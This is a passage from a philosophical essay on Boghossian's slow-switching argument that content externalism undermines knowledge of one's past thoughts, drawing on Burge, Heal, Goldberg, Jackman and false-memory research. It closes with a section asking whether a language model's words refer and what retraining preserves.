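The Encyclopedia's explanation also requires that the danger be absent at t1. That is true of Oscar, but Boghossian's thinker has already gone back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth several times by then, so the danger is already present for him.

An externalist can still explain the loss by appealing to self-verifying judgements. While the thinker is judging his present thought, he cannot mistake it for its twin, however often he has been moved between environments. He is like a driver standing inside a real barn, whose knowledge is not threatened by the fake barns outside until she drives away and has to rely on memory. The thinker loses this protection between t1 and t2, which explains why he loses the knowledge even though the danger was there all along.

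Learning more can also remove knowledge. If someone tells the driver about the fakes, she may reasonably lose confidence in what she saw at two o'clock. Faria points out that even Burge accepts something like this for switched thinkers, since someone who discovers the switch may lose the ability to preserve past thoughts. Burge therefore recognises a way of losing knowledge that Boghossian left out, although Burge does not think that moving to Twin Earth is enough by itself to cause the loss.

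### A concept lost and regained

Brueckner applies this reasoning to a thinker who loses the concept of chicory in one move and regains it in a later one. The thinker now says, "I remember that I was thinking at t1 that chicory is bitter." This is true, because he did think so and he has the right concept again. Brueckner is willing to call this a memory but not knowledge.

Brueckner's reason depends on what the thinker has learned. If nobody has told the thinker about the moves, he has a justified true belief about his old thought, but he can't rule out the relevant alternative that someone switched him. If he has heard about the moves but doesn't know which place he is in, his belief is no longer justified. In both cases, Brueckner says, the thinker remembers without knowing, which is a counterexample to premise (1).

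Kraay doubts that this is memory. The thinker happens to be back in a place where his word has its old meaning, and had he ended up somewhere else, he would have got the thought wrong. Kraay objects that Brueckner cannot distinguish a memory from a statement about the past that is true by luck. Brueckner admits that the causal link is unusual, because the thinker has gained and lost the concept, and that if the link is inadequate, this is a memory failure after all.

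The conditions for preserving a thought, drawn earlier from Burge's account, support Kraay. If the old thought had been about twicory, a recollection that preserved it would now be about twicory too. But if the thinker has only the concept of chicory and uses it for whatever he recalls, he would report a thought about chicory either way. His report is true, but the content of the old thought doesn't explain why. For Brueckner's example to work, some trace of the original concept would have to remain while the concept was absent, and later help restore the content. It would then be unclear whether he had lost the concept or had only been unable to use it.

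Bernecker's view that remembering does not require knowing doesn't depend on this peculiar case. Suppose a woman remembers locking her front door, but her husband, honestly mistaken, insists that he found it open. She may no longer be justified in believing that she locked it, and so may no longer know it, but she still remembers locking it. If this is right, premise (1) fails even in Boghossian's own wording, on which the thinker *remembers everything* he knew. The other replies leave that wording alone and dispute the step from not remembering to having forgotten. Many philosophers would say, however, that once the woman has good reason to doubt that she locked the door, she only seems to remember locking it, and they can keep Boghossian's platitude.

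### Keeping a belief by changing it

Faria compares the memory argument with one that Mark Richard published in 1981 about belief and time. Richard's target was temporalism, the view that some complete contents are true at one time and false at another. A temporalist may say that "Nixon is president" expresses such a content, which was true in 1970 and is false now. The opposing view, eternalism, says that a complete content always specifies its time, so its truth never changes. Richard asks us to consider this reasoning:

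1. Mary believed that Nixon was president.
2. Mary still believes everything she once believed.
3. So Mary believes that Nixon is president.

The reasoning is clearly bad, because Mary can keep her old belief without thinking that Nixon is in office today. But if the content of her belief was that Nixon is president, with no date attached, then keeping the belief would mean believing now that Nixon is president. Richard concludes that temporalists cannot explain how people retain beliefs. An eternalist can say that Mary believed, and still believes, that Nixon was president at a certain time.

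The temporalist answers that keeping a belief about the present requires changing it. Gottlob Frege remarked that someone who wants to repeat tomorrow what he said with the word "today" must say "yesterday". Likewise, Mary keeps her belief by coming to believe that Nixon *was* president.

Richard foresaw this answer. In his example, Mary believes early in 1964 that Lyndon Johnson will be re-elected, and she is right. In 1966 she believes that he will be re-elected again, but by 1968 she has given up the second belief. If both beliefs had the content "Johnson will be re-elected", she could not keep one without keeping the other. Temporalists can reply that expressions of tense may include dates or intervals, so that Mary keeps the belief that he would win in 1964 and drops the belief that he would win in 1968.

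Richard and Boghossian both combine a theory of content with the assumption that a person has kept everything, and each derives a result that is hard to accept. In both cases the natural reply is that a person may have to do something to keep a thought. The comparison also helps explain how Oscar could lose something without a fault in his memory. Mary knows that time is passing and changes her tenses without effort. But if "water" now means twater in everything Oscar says, he would have to switch to a phrase such as "the liquid I drank in those days" to keep his old thought. He has no reason to do so, because he doesn't know that he has moved.

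Faria draws a bleaker conclusion. He accepts both temporalism and externalism, considers both problems unsolvable, and thinks people must put up with losing some of their thoughts. The temporalist's answer works only if everything except the tense stays fixed, and externalism allows the other concepts to change unnoticed. The parallel doesn't by itself justify this pessimism, since a follower of Burge will deny that Oscar's old concept has changed. But because people can lose only thoughts they once had, someone can accept Faria's conclusion and still reject Boghossian's.

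### What Boghossian can stipulate

Boghossian might respond by stipulating that Oscar has a perfect memory and meets every condition for knowing his old thought through it. Premise (1) is then beyond dispute, but the stipulation is fully open to Brueckner's objection that the switch may rule it out. The conditions include having the necessary concepts and not being in a situation like the fake-barn case, and the switch may take away those concepts or put Oscar in such a situation.

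If he stipulates only that Oscar's brain is healthy, the story is coherent but does not rule out the losses of knowledge that externalists describe. He can still ask whether the self-verifying judgement at t1 was knowledge.

Boghossian's best response is probably to press that point. In a 1992 paper that Faria quotes, Boghossian calls the assurance offered by accounts like Burge's "hollow", because it brings "none of the usual consequences of first-person authority about thought content". He might say that someone who could not tell a water thought from its twin even at t1 had very little knowledge to lose. This is a serious complaint about self-verifying judgements, but it no longer relies on memory. Boghossian would also be assuming that such judgements are not knowledge, which the memory argument was supposed to show.

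### Bernecker and Goldberg on whether meanings alone can cause the loss

This leaves open whether a switch can make someone lose a memory when nothing has gone wrong in the brain. In his 2010 book on memory, Bernecker argued that it can, because the stored memory keeps its old content while Oscar loses the concept he needs to recall it.

Sanford Goldberg replied that Bernecker's argument does not establish this. One can question why Oscar's past surroundings are enough to give the stored memory its content but not enough to give the same content to the thought he has when he retrieves it. Bernecker has to say that the new surroundings do not affect the stored memory but do affect the concept Oscar needs to recall it. He might say that storing a memory is passive, whereas recalling it means having a thought with one's current concepts. But that comes close to Ludlow's reason for holding that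 present surroundings fix the content of a recollection, a view that Bernecker had given up.

Boghossian would gain little if Goldberg were right. If moving to Twin Earth does not by itself deprive Oscar of the memory, Oscar may still remember what he was thinking, and premise (3) is in doubt. If Bernecker is right, Oscar has lost knowledge he once had. Which of them is right depends largely on whether several years among new neighbours would destroy the old concept, and Bernecker's account assumes that they would.

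## Whether the old concept survives the switch

Burge's reply to premise (3), the claim that Oscar does not know at t2 what he was thinking at t1, works only if Oscar still has the concept of water after several years on Twin Earth. Bernecker thinks Oscar has lost that concept.

### What might have happened to "water"

Most of the debate is limited to replacement and addition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other possibilities. Oscar may have formed a concept that covers both liquids, or there may be no definite answer to which liquid he is thinking about.

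Replacement is the simplest option. Oscar has one word, uses it in one way and lets one group of people correct him, so it is natural to credit him with one concept. Nobody then has to explain which of two concepts a particular thought involves. Ludlow, Tye and William Lycan accept replacement, and de Sá Pereira says that all presentists about memory must. If they are right, premise (3) is true. Gibbons agrees that replacement leaves no way to save Oscar's knowledge of his past thoughts, and suggests that this may be a reason to reject it. This is not a strong reason, since being kidnapped and moved between planets might well make someone lose knowledge.

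Burge prefers addition. In a 1998 note that Kraay quotes, he says that replacement was never part of the switching cases as he understood them: "Cohabitation was always the assumed case." He adds that he left replacement uncriticised in 1988 largely because he thought it clearly implausible. His readers could hardly have known this, since, as Kraay observes in a review of the volume containing the note, Burge nowhere explicitly endorsed addition in his earlier work, whereas Boghossian did mention it. Burge's 1988 thinker shuttles between the planets for decades, definitely thinking one thought on some occasions and its twin on others. This is compatible with his having both concepts throughout or losing and regaining each of them as he travels.

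Burge argues for addition on the grounds that "concepts mark abilities", and that people don't generally lose an ability by moving around and acquiring new concepts, especially if they still have a use for the old ones. Learning Italian, for example, doesn't make someone lose her French. This argument doesn't depend on what Burge had in mind in 1988. Gibbons similarly argues that contact with a new liquid explains how Oscar gains a concept, but that it is "not at all clear how it can take one away". Gibbons finds it fairly clear that Oscar is thinking about water if he says on Twin Earth that the water was really salty the first time he swam in the ocean.

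Gibbons also argues that externalists have no reason to deny that the two concepts can coexist. They already accept that Oscar and Twin Oscar, or Oscar at t1 and Oscar at t2, can be alike inside and yet think different things because of their histories. Two of Oscar's thoughts on a single afternoon could then differ in the same way, if one traces back to Earth and the other to Twin Earth.

A defender of replacement could answer that Oscar loses the old concept because he has left his linguistic community, not because the liquid is different. On Burge's view, having the concept of arthritis depends on how other people use the word, and Oscar has not spoken to anyone on Earth for years. A referee suggested to Kraay that concepts might survive a move between planets with different liquids but not a move between social groups. Kraay replied that the two moves are alike in the relevant respects,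 so evidence of loss in one case would be evidence of loss in the other. This seems too quick, because Oscar's willingness to accept correction can shift from one group to another, while nothing can undo his past contact with water. Still, he may also be willing to defer to the people who taught him the word, and moving does not end that willingness.

If addition is right, premise (3) loses its main support, though Oscar may still use the wrong concept when he looks back.

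Oscar's concept might instead widen to cover both liquids. This would fit his behaviour, since he treats whatever he learns about either liquid as information about a single substance. According to Kraay, Bernecker briefly considered this possibility in 1998 for the time just after a switch. If Oscar gains the wider concept and keeps the old one, he can still think his old thought. If the wider concept replaces the old one, he can judge only that he was thinking that water-or-twater is wet. He did not think that at t1, when he had no opinion about twater, so in this case premise (3) is true.

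Still, his mistake would be less serious than the one presentists attribute to him. "There is water in the glass" entails "There is water or twater in the glass", so by Bernecker's looser standard of similarity, he might still count as remembering the first thought. He would not meet that standard with "Water is wet", because it does not entail that twater is wet too.

Ruth Millikan raises the possibility that the question has no answer. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), she imagines that someone takes Putnam to Twin Earth without his knowledge, and he replaces his double there. The history of his thoughts connects them with water and with his own wife, but his dispositions now connect them with twater and with his double's wife. Millikan asks whether it is "more than a verbal question" what, if anything, these thoughts refer to.

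If it is not, Boghossian can't assert that Oscar fails to know his old thought, and Burge can't assert that he knows it. Someone might insist that knowledge requires a belief with a definite content, which would make premise (3) true after all. But Oscar's thoughts had a definite content before he moved, so this kind of ignorance at t2 would not be evidence that he was ignorant at t1.

### Heal on unfinished switches

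Heal (1998) argues that a slow switch is likely never to be completed. She was answering Tye, who claimed that when Oscar says he now drinks nothing but water but used to drink it with gin, "water" means twater both times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Heal allows this reading but points out that one might just as well argue in the opposite direction:

1. In the part about gin, "water" means water, because it helps to express a memory of the stuff on Earth.
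2. In the part about the present, "water" means the same as it does in the part about gin.
3. So in the part about the present, "water" means water.

Tye's reading makes Oscar wrong about the gin, and this one makes him wrong about what he drinks now. Heal thinks the better interpretation may depend on our purposes. For example, a doctor on Twin Earth asking about Oscar's diet would presumably care more about what he drinks now, and a biographer would care more about the gin. The remark therefore can't show that recollections take their content from present surroundings.

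Tye had relied on what Oscar would point to if asked what he meant by "water". Heal also says that in the first two or three days after the move, Oscar would offer "a mixed bag". He might mention what is in his glass and what comes out of the tap, which are twater, but also what he bathed in last week and what he skated on last winter, which were water. She asks under what conditions the switch would then be complete.

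Her answer draws on Putnam's account of words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold". Some objects serve as standards for the word, and it applies to other things if they resemble those objects in the right way. People can use such words only because they remember particular specimens and can generally recognise them again. Slow switching is then a change of standards, in which specimens that Oscar remembers and can identify on Twin Earth replace the ones he knew on Earth. How long he has lived there, or how much twater he has drunk, matters only if it helps bring about this change.

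Heal has reason to doubt that the change is ever complete. Oscar still remembers the lake he skated on, and he would still give it as an example of water. According to Kraay, Heal sees no reason to think that he ever loses all cognitive contact with Earth.

Her account also raises a problem for the memory argument. If the old specimens stop being standards only when Oscar forgets them, a thinker who forgets nothing never completes the switch. Boghossian could not then use replacement to support premise (3) while also holding premise (2), that Oscar forgets nothing. Perhaps Oscar could remember the old specimens without treating them as standards, just as people remember the metal bar that once defined the metre. But scientists decided to stop using the bar as a standard, and Oscar has made no such decision about the specimens.

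### Goldberg's guidelines

The Encyclopedia says that almost no externalist has discussed at length how to choose between these interpretations. One exception is Goldberg (2005), in *(Nonstandard) lessons of world-switching cases*, who offers some tentative guidelines. By default, we should interpret Oscar by his current surroundings. Three circumstances may override the default:

- Oscar has only just arrived from Earth.
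- His justification for a belief is reasonable only if we interpret him by his old surroundings.
- He intends to report a particular event from memory, and the event in fact happened on Earth.

It may be unclear whether the second or third circumstance is enough by itself. Goldberg suggests that either is enough if Oscar, on learning about the switch, would also disavow the Twin Earth interpretation of his words. Here is how the guidelines seem to apply to three things that Oscar might say at t2:

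| What Oscar says | Does anything override the default? | What he might say on learning of the switch | What "water" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's water in the kettle" | No | "I meant what's in the kettle" | Twater |
| "I was thinking that water is wet", about a morning on Earth | Yes, because he means to report a particular event there | "I meant the stuff I knew back then" | Water |
| "Cold water gives me hiccups", after years of hiccups on both planets | Apparently not, because he reports no particular event and has good evidence on either interpretation | "I meant both" | Twater |

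Only the second sentence matters to Boghossian's argument, and the guidelines make it true. But they may not give Burge everything he needs, because preservative memory requires Oscar to think the old thought again, and describing what it was about is not enough. Suppose Oscar intends "water" to pick out the stuff he mixed with gin long ago. The Encyclopedia notes that this description fits the liquid on Earth even if we interpret Oscar's words by his surroundings on Twin Earth. He could therefore refer to water after losing the concept of it, just as I can refer to a stranger as "whoever rang the bell".

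What Oscar would disavow after learning of the switch may be a poor guide to what he meant before. If Gibbons is right that the news gives Oscar two new concepts, Oscar's answer may reflect a distinction he has only just learned to draw.

### Letting Oscar interpret himself

Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, thinks Goldberg's guidelines give roughly the right results but do not explain why Oscar's words have these contents. Bernecker had complained that defenders of addition offer no mechanism that determines which concept a thought involves. Jackman's mechanism is his Self-Interpretation Principle. Under this principle, when a person's commitments conflict, their words have whatever meanings preserve the truth of the commitments they would keep if they noticed the conflict.

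The importance of a commitment can change with the context. Jackman imagines a freckled seven-year-old, Frank, who has covered his school with graffiti. Someone says that the principal should call Frank's mother, and that Frank probably gets his freckles from his mother. If Frank is adopted, "mother" probably refers to a different woman each time, even if the speaker doesn't know he is. Who is raising Frank matters most in the first remark, while who contributed to his genes matters most in the second.

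Jackman applies this to John, who is moved to Twin Earth at age 12. At 52, John says he remembers swimming in Lake Ontario when he was 11 and thinking that the water was freezing. If he is just reflecting on his youth, his belief that he really felt that freezing water carries a lot of weight, so he is plausibly thinking about water. But if he and his family are discussing whether to swim at a place where he thinks he once swam, his beliefs about the lake they may visit carry more weight, so it is more plausible that he means twater and misremembers his old thought.

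In other contexts, "water" might cover both liquids. Jackman's example is a man who says that ever since he was seven he has felt "off" all day unless he starts the morning by splashing cold water on his face. Letting the word cover both liquids seems a better way to treat Oscar's hiccups than interpreting him by his current surroundings. The longer John stays on Twin Earth, the less often his old commitments will outweigh the new ones, but Jackman says the old ones "don't simply disappear".

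If Jackman is right, premise (3) may be false while Oscar is reminiscing and true an hour later when he is planning a swim. It is odd that someone could lose and regain knowledge so easily. But Boghossian asks what Oscar was thinking at t1, and a question about the past favours the old concept. Premise (3) is therefore probably false in the context where Boghossian needs it to be true.

The principle gives no clear answer if Oscar would be equally willing to give up either set of commitments. Jackman accepts that in such cases people may have no firm idea what someone is referring to.

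### Why more cases will not settle it

Jackman also explains why philosophers' intuitions about these cases conflict. Burge tends to put his arthritis patient in a doctor's office, where medical usage matters, while critics such as Donald Davidson and Akeel Bilgrami choose situations where it matters less. Each side generalises from its own example. The stories also leave out what matters most to the patient, so readers fill in their own priorities. Gibbons's example of the childhood swim similarly favours addition, because Oscar is talking only about the past.

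A general theory of what fixes the content of thoughts would be more useful, but the available theories give different answers. Gareth Evans thought that a name generally refers to the dominant source of the information that the speaker associates with it. If an impostor had replaced Napoleon in 1814, Evans says, a historian who credited "Napoleon" with fighting skilfully at Waterloo would be wrong, because the name would still refer to the original man. If "water" works like this, all the thoughts Oscar expresses with the word are about the old liquid until twater becomes the dominant source of his information. They then all become thoughts about twater, including his childhood memories. The new concept would have replaced the old one, and premise (3) would be true.

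Keith Donnellan thought that the point of a remark could affect who a name refers to. He imagined a student who meets a man at a party, wrongly takes him for a famous philosopher called J. L. Aston-Martin, and stays friends with him for years. When the student uses the name, he usually means his friend. But if he says he knows Aston-Martin in order to claim acquaintance with a famous man, he means the philosopher. If "water" works like this, Oscar can still use it for the old liquid when talking about his life on Earth, and premise (3) is in doubt.

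Both theories are compatible with externalism, so an externalist who wants to accept or reject premise (3) has to argue for a more specific account of how surroundings help determine content.

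## Whether human memory preserves content

Burge explained how memory could preserve a thought's content when someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth, but he offered no evidence that human memory works this way. Many psychologists think people partly reconstruct the past whenever they recall it. Suppose Oscar reconstructs a morning on Earth from his current beliefs. Most of his beliefs about "water" may now come from years of drinking twater, so his recollection might not have the content Burge expects.

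According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, the idea that memory stores things unchanged runs from Plato, who compared the mind to a wax tablet, through Augustine to Locke and Hume, with Burge as a recent example. On this view, stored items may decay or become hard to retrieve, but they otherwise stay the same.

Burge defines a purely preservative process as one that "introduces no subject matter" and adds nothing to the justification of a belief (quoted in Malmgren, *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*). To answer Boghossian, he mainly needs the first part, which concerns content. If Oscar recalls the right thought, he still knows what he was thinking, even if he has picked up some extra support for it along the way.

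### The Hall of Records

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, attack the claim about grounds, specifically Burge's view that relying on memory in a long proof leaves its justification a priori. They do not discuss switched thinkers.

One example is Annie, who believes Pythagoras's theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have seen a proof or taken her teacher's word for it. If memory alone now makes her belief a priori, then her belief that George Washington was president is a priori too, since she holds it in the same way. Burge could say that the answer depends on how she first acquired the belief. But then two people could have all the same beliefs, reasons and memories today, and only one would be justified a priori, because she worked through a proof twenty years ago.

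Christensen and Kornblith admit that this is not decisive, because some philosophers accept that justification can depend on the past. Burge has little reason to be troubled by it, since he already thinks that two people who are alike inside can think different things because their histories differ.

Christensen and Kornblith's other argument draws on psychology. They think the phrase "purely preservative" suggests a "Hall of Records", where a photograph of the passing scene is filed and later taken out. Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval. Christensen and Kornblith say that people's interests and other beliefs affect all three stages, even when memory is working correctly. People's memories tend to fit their other beliefs, because those beliefs help them retain the memories.

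They relied on books from the 1970s, but the general picture has lasted. In a 2025 article in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Nagy, Orbán and Wu also hold that people interpret experience using what they already know and expect, though they add that the computational principles behind this remain unclear.

To show that this matters for justification, Christensen and Kornblith compare two people who believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both once had good reasons for the belief but have forgotten them. Sophie remembers the fact only because it connects with other things she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings. Sam remembers it only because it connects with a crackpot's book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb and discovered the polio vaccine but takes no position on whether the Vikings preceded Columbus. Christensen and Kornblith judge that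 Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. They infer that if the beliefs that sustain a memory are empirical, the justification the memory provides is empirical too.

Christensen and Kornblith's example is less clear than they suggest. A student may remember the order of the planets only because of a silly sentence whose words begin with the right letters. She has no reason to think the sentence is true, but that does not make her belief about their order unjustified. Christensen and Kornblith can answer that she infers nothing from the sentence, whereas Sam's beliefs about the Vikings support one another. But if the rest of the book gives Sam a reason to think the Vikings came first, and he relies on that reason, he is no longer just remembering. If it gives him no such reason, the book seems to help him the way the silly sentence helps the student.

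Burge replied in *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997) by clarifying and developing his original account. Christensen and Kornblith had conceded that some remembered mathematics may not depend on empirical beliefs, and that only further research could establish how much does. Philosophers still disagree about how rebuilt memories justify anything. *The justificatory power of memory experience* (2024), for example, raises problems for dogmatism, roughly the view that seeming to remember something is enough to give a person some reason to believe it.

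Sam believes that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus, whether or not his belief is justified. The comparison with Sophie works only if she and Sam have the same belief. So the example gives no reason to think that a memory's content changes with the beliefs that sustain it.

A critic of Burge can nevertheless turn the psychology into an objection about content:

1. When Oscar recalls a morning on Earth, he uses his general beliefs to fill the gaps in what remains of the experience.
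2. At t2, most of his general beliefs about "water" come from his dealings with twater.
3. So his recollection gets its content at least partly from twater.

In Gibbons's terms, this critic claims that every recollection is partly an inference, but step 3 doesn't follow from that claim. Oscar's general beliefs might supply the colour of the glass and the time of day without supplying the concept he uses to think about what was in it.

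### A word that was not on the list

A simple experiment can show how much people add to their memories. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) adapted a method that James Deese had used in 1959. Participants studied lists of 12 words, each list made up of associates of a word that was left out. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". When participants recalled the words immediately afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time, and they later recognised it with high confidence as one they had studied.

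In a second experiment with a larger set of lists, false recall rose to 55%. On a later recognition test, participants accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had studied. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott later tested 36 such lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found large differences between them. The most effective lists misled at least 60% of participants.

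These participants had normal memories and hardly any time to forget. They were wrong about what was on the list, but this does not mean the content of their thoughts had changed. A participant who claims that "sleep" was on the list makes a definite claim that anyone can check against the list and find false. She probably makes the mistake because she understands the words as she always has, since the meanings of "bed" and "rest" connect them with "sleep".

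Oscar could have the opposite problem. Suppose he studied a list containing "water" on Earth and recalls every word of it at t2. He would get full marks, because a recall test compares the words people produce with the words they studied. But if presentists are right, he can no longer recall the thought that "water" expressed for him when he studied the list.

One explanation of false recall should worry Burge more. Someone studying "bed" and "rest" may think of sleep, and later mistake her own thought for a word on the list. Her memory has kept the content of the thought but lost its source. Burge requires preservative memory to keep the thinker's attitude as well as the content. If people easily confuse words they thought of with words they read, they may also confuse ideas they only considered with ideas they accepted. Oscar might then recall a thought about water and be wrong about whether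 he believed it.

### Stored traces and imagined pasts

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who mentally reconstructs a past event is remembering it. Causal theories, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher made prominent in 1966, require the original experience to leave a trace that helps produce the recollection. On these theories, a man who saw a fire as a child, forgot it completely and now pictures it accurately from a newspaper report is not remembering the fire. Bernecker also holds a causal theory.

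Simulation theorists, such as Kourken Michaelian, think that remembering is a kind of imagining. On their view, a person remembers an event from their past if they imagine it using a system that works properly and is generally reliable. A causal chain from the event to the recollection is not necessary.

Causal theories seem to suit Burge better, because his account also connects the recollection with the earlier thought. But he also needs the recollection to keep the earlier thought's content, and a trace doesn't guarantee that. Presentists can agree that Oscar's morning on Earth left a trace that produces his recollection, and still insist that the recollection is about twater.

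Burge's account requires the content of a recollection to depend on the content of the earlier thought. On a simulation theory, Oscar might count as remembering without this dependence, but the theory does not imply that he lacks it. He may imagine his old kitchen with his old concept of water, if he still has it. If he uses the concept of twater instead, he will be wrong every time he reports a thought about water from his life on Earth, so it is doubtful that the process is reliable enough for a simulation theorist to call it remembering.

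Some philosophers of memory have proposed that a recollection gets its reference from the original experience, so memory does not have to store that experience's content. This resembles Lawlor's idea that a later thought can refer back to an earlier one. If the proposal is right, Oscar could forget nearly every detail of the morning, reconstruct it inaccurately, and still be thinking about water.

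A theory of remembering may not settle what memories are about. In *The metaphysics of memory*, Fernández defends a functionalist theory, on which a mental state counts as remembering because of the role it plays in a person's mind. He describes the theory as neutral about what kinds of contents memories have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory raises doubts about whether a single theory can cover every kind of memory. This matters for Oscar because he need not relive the morning to know what he was thinking. He may have kept the belief that he was thinking it, as Gibbons suggested, and evidence about how people reconstruct scenes from memory may not apply to such beliefs.

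### Richardson's defence of externalism

Richardson wants to use the science of memory to defend externalism. His 2025 article in *Mind & Language* responds to Boghossian's attack on what Richardson calls the inclusion view, which uses Burge's self-verifying judgements to explain self-knowledge. Bernecker recalls being troubled even as a doctoral student by how little this view explains.

Richardson answers the memory argument by combining basic memory science with elements of a theory of what memories of past events represent. He thinks a science-based treatment of slow switching promises to replace purely a priori ones and leads to a new view of how theories of memory relate to theories of self-knowledge.

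Scientific evidence might help externalists even if Burge is wrong about memory. Boghossian assumed that a memory in good order keeps whatever went into it, which is close to the Hall of Records. If people with good memories regularly lose or alter what they learned, Oscar's ignorance at t2 is unsurprising and is no evidence of what he knew at t1. Evidence that people rebuild the past therefore threatens both Boghossian's premise (1), that a thinker who forgets nothing still knows what they knew, and Burge's objection to premise (3).

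Boghossian could stipulate a thinker with a better memory than any human's, but he could not learn from experiments on humans how such a memory would behave after the thinker moved to Twin Earth.

For a similar reason, science is unlikely to replace the a priori debate altogether. Boghossian asks whether externalism is compatible with self-knowledge. The two are compatible if a thinker with an unusually faithful memory could know his past thoughts even though his surroundings had fixed their content, whether or not anyone has such a memory. Psychology is more useful for finding out how often real people know what they used to think.

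### What memory is for

Burge might say that memory has the function of preserving content, even if it often fails to do so. Similarly, an acorn's function is to grow into an oak, though most acorns never do. False recall would then count as a failure of memory. Since Boghossian stipulates that Oscar's memory has not failed, how often other people's memories fail would not matter to the argument.

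This reply depends on what counts as a failure of memory. *Reconstructing Memory* opposes the traditional view that memory's function is to reproduce the past as faithfully as possible, and that false remembering is therefore a malfunction. It claims that in remembering "there is nothing that is literally brought back to mind". According to Bensusan (2025), in *When remembering gets it wrong*, Felipe De Brigard treats memory for past events as part of a larger system for thinking about hypothetical situations. Such a system might be working well even when Oscar remembers a plausible morning at the tap instead of the one he actually had.

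Burge bases this function of memory on the needs of reasoning, not on biology. In a passage that Christensen and Kornblith quote, he writes, "Any reasoning in time must use memory." People do finish proofs, so memory must preserve content for at least a few minutes.

That is much less than Oscar needs. People could still reason if they gradually lost their premises after drawing conclusions from them. A slow switch takes years, and the need to remember premises during a proof does not show that memory has the function of preserving a passing thought for that long.

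### Rebuilding with the same concepts

Burge can also accept that people reconstruct past events in memory but deny that this changes the concepts they use to think about those events. A woman who knows that her hosts usually serve red wine may remember drinking red at a dinner where she drank white. She has the colour wrong, but she is still thinking about wine, as she was at the dinner. The experiments on false recall fit this reply, since participants misremembered which words were on the lists but did not misunderstand the words.

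Gentry and Buckner, in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, review two arguments that make the reply less secure. Some philosophers and psychologists question whether there is a sharp line between episodic memory, which is memory for particular events, and semantic memory, which is memory for general knowledge, such as what water is like. They argue that memories of events gradually turn into general knowledge, and that people build memories of events out of general knowledge when they store and recall them.

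If people do compose their recollections this way, Oscar's general knowledge at t2 supplies the concepts in his recollection. Burge's reply then works only under concept addition, and even then something must lead Oscar to use the right concept. What he retains of the original event might do this, but that becomes less likely as his memory of it fades. After enough years, he may have only a general belief that he has always thought water was wet, and remember no particular morning on Earth that would connect this belief with the old liquid.

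### What psychologists could find out

Burge and Ludlow could agree on everything that happened in Oscar's brain as he recalled his kitchen and still disagree about whether he was recalling a thought about water or one about twater. Both are externalists, so neither thinks that facts about Oscar's brain are enough to determine what he is thinking.

Psychologists can also study people's histories to find out whether any trace of an event remains, whether people who learned different things at first also recall different things later, and whether someone who learns two uses of a word keeps separate beliefs for each. A good subject would be an American who has lived in London for years without noticing that the British call a different leaf "chicory". Psychologists could check whether, when she talks about the chicory she ate as a child, she mentions only what she learned in America or includes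 things she has since learned about the London leaf. It is more plausible that she has two concepts if the two sets of beliefs stay apart without her noticing, and harder to say that she has kept the old one if they mix freely.

Such tests could not establish everything that preservation requires, because the content of a recollection must also depend on the content of the original thought. If Oscar had grown up on Twin Earth, he would have said the same words, and his brain might have been in the same state. Psychologists could show that his recollection would have had a different cause, but Burge and the presentists disagree about whether it would therefore have had a different content.

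Kraay was therefore only partly right to look to science to settle the dispute between Burge and Ludlow. If scientists found that nothing of the original thought remained in Oscar's memory, Burge could not explain how Oscar recalls it. But if they found an intact trace, they would still need a philosophical theory of content to work out which liquid Oscar was thinking about.

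## What a retrained model's weights keep

Researchers can copy a language model's weights, retrain the model and compare the two versions number by number, which nobody can do with Oscar's brain. But the memory argument applies to a model only if the model has states whose content depends partly on its surroundings. If its states have no content, it has no thoughts for retraining to change. If their content depends only on how the model processes text, two models with the same weights have the same thoughts, and nobody needs to look outside a model to find out whether its thoughts have changed.

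No philosopher appears to have applied the memory argument to language models in print. Burge's and Boghossian's reasoning can be extended to such models, but neither philosopher has endorsed the extension.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

The case for externalism begins with how words refer. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it, so if Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

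A model learns from text that members of this community wrote, so its words have the same history as theirs. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world need not stop its words from referring. They leave open whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense and make no claim about whether the model itself refers to anything.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI systems more broadly. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates borrowers. Following Evans's theory of names, they suggest it can refer to a borrower called Lucie because she is the dominant source of a body of information it received, even if some of it is false. They think externalists have tied their theories too closely to humans, and that a more abstract version would cover machines.

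Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that speakers borrow a word's reference only if they intend to. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is not using it to refer to the emperor. In their view, a model cannot have this intention, even implicitly, because training teaches it only to predict the next piece of text. They add that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word means the animal or a cricket bat.

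The point about "bat" is weak, because the code is the same only when the word enters the network. Later layers combine it with the surrounding words, so the model can end up in different internal states for the two meanings. The point about intention is harder to answer. Mandelkern and Linzen say the intention would have to be slight enough for a young child to have, and they warn against demanding more of models than of children. But according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), nobody should trivialise what it takes to belong to a linguistic community.

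Others object to models' causal history, arguing that next-word prediction is the wrong kind of training to produce understanding. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies that developers also train models on people's reactions to the models' answers, and that a model may learn to represent what people think in order to do well in that training.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model has no content for retraining to preserve. Even if they are wrong and a model's words do refer, a further argument is needed to show that the model has thoughts, beliefs and knowledge. Applying Burge's conditions to a model requires assuming that such an argument succeeds.

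### One name for two ferries

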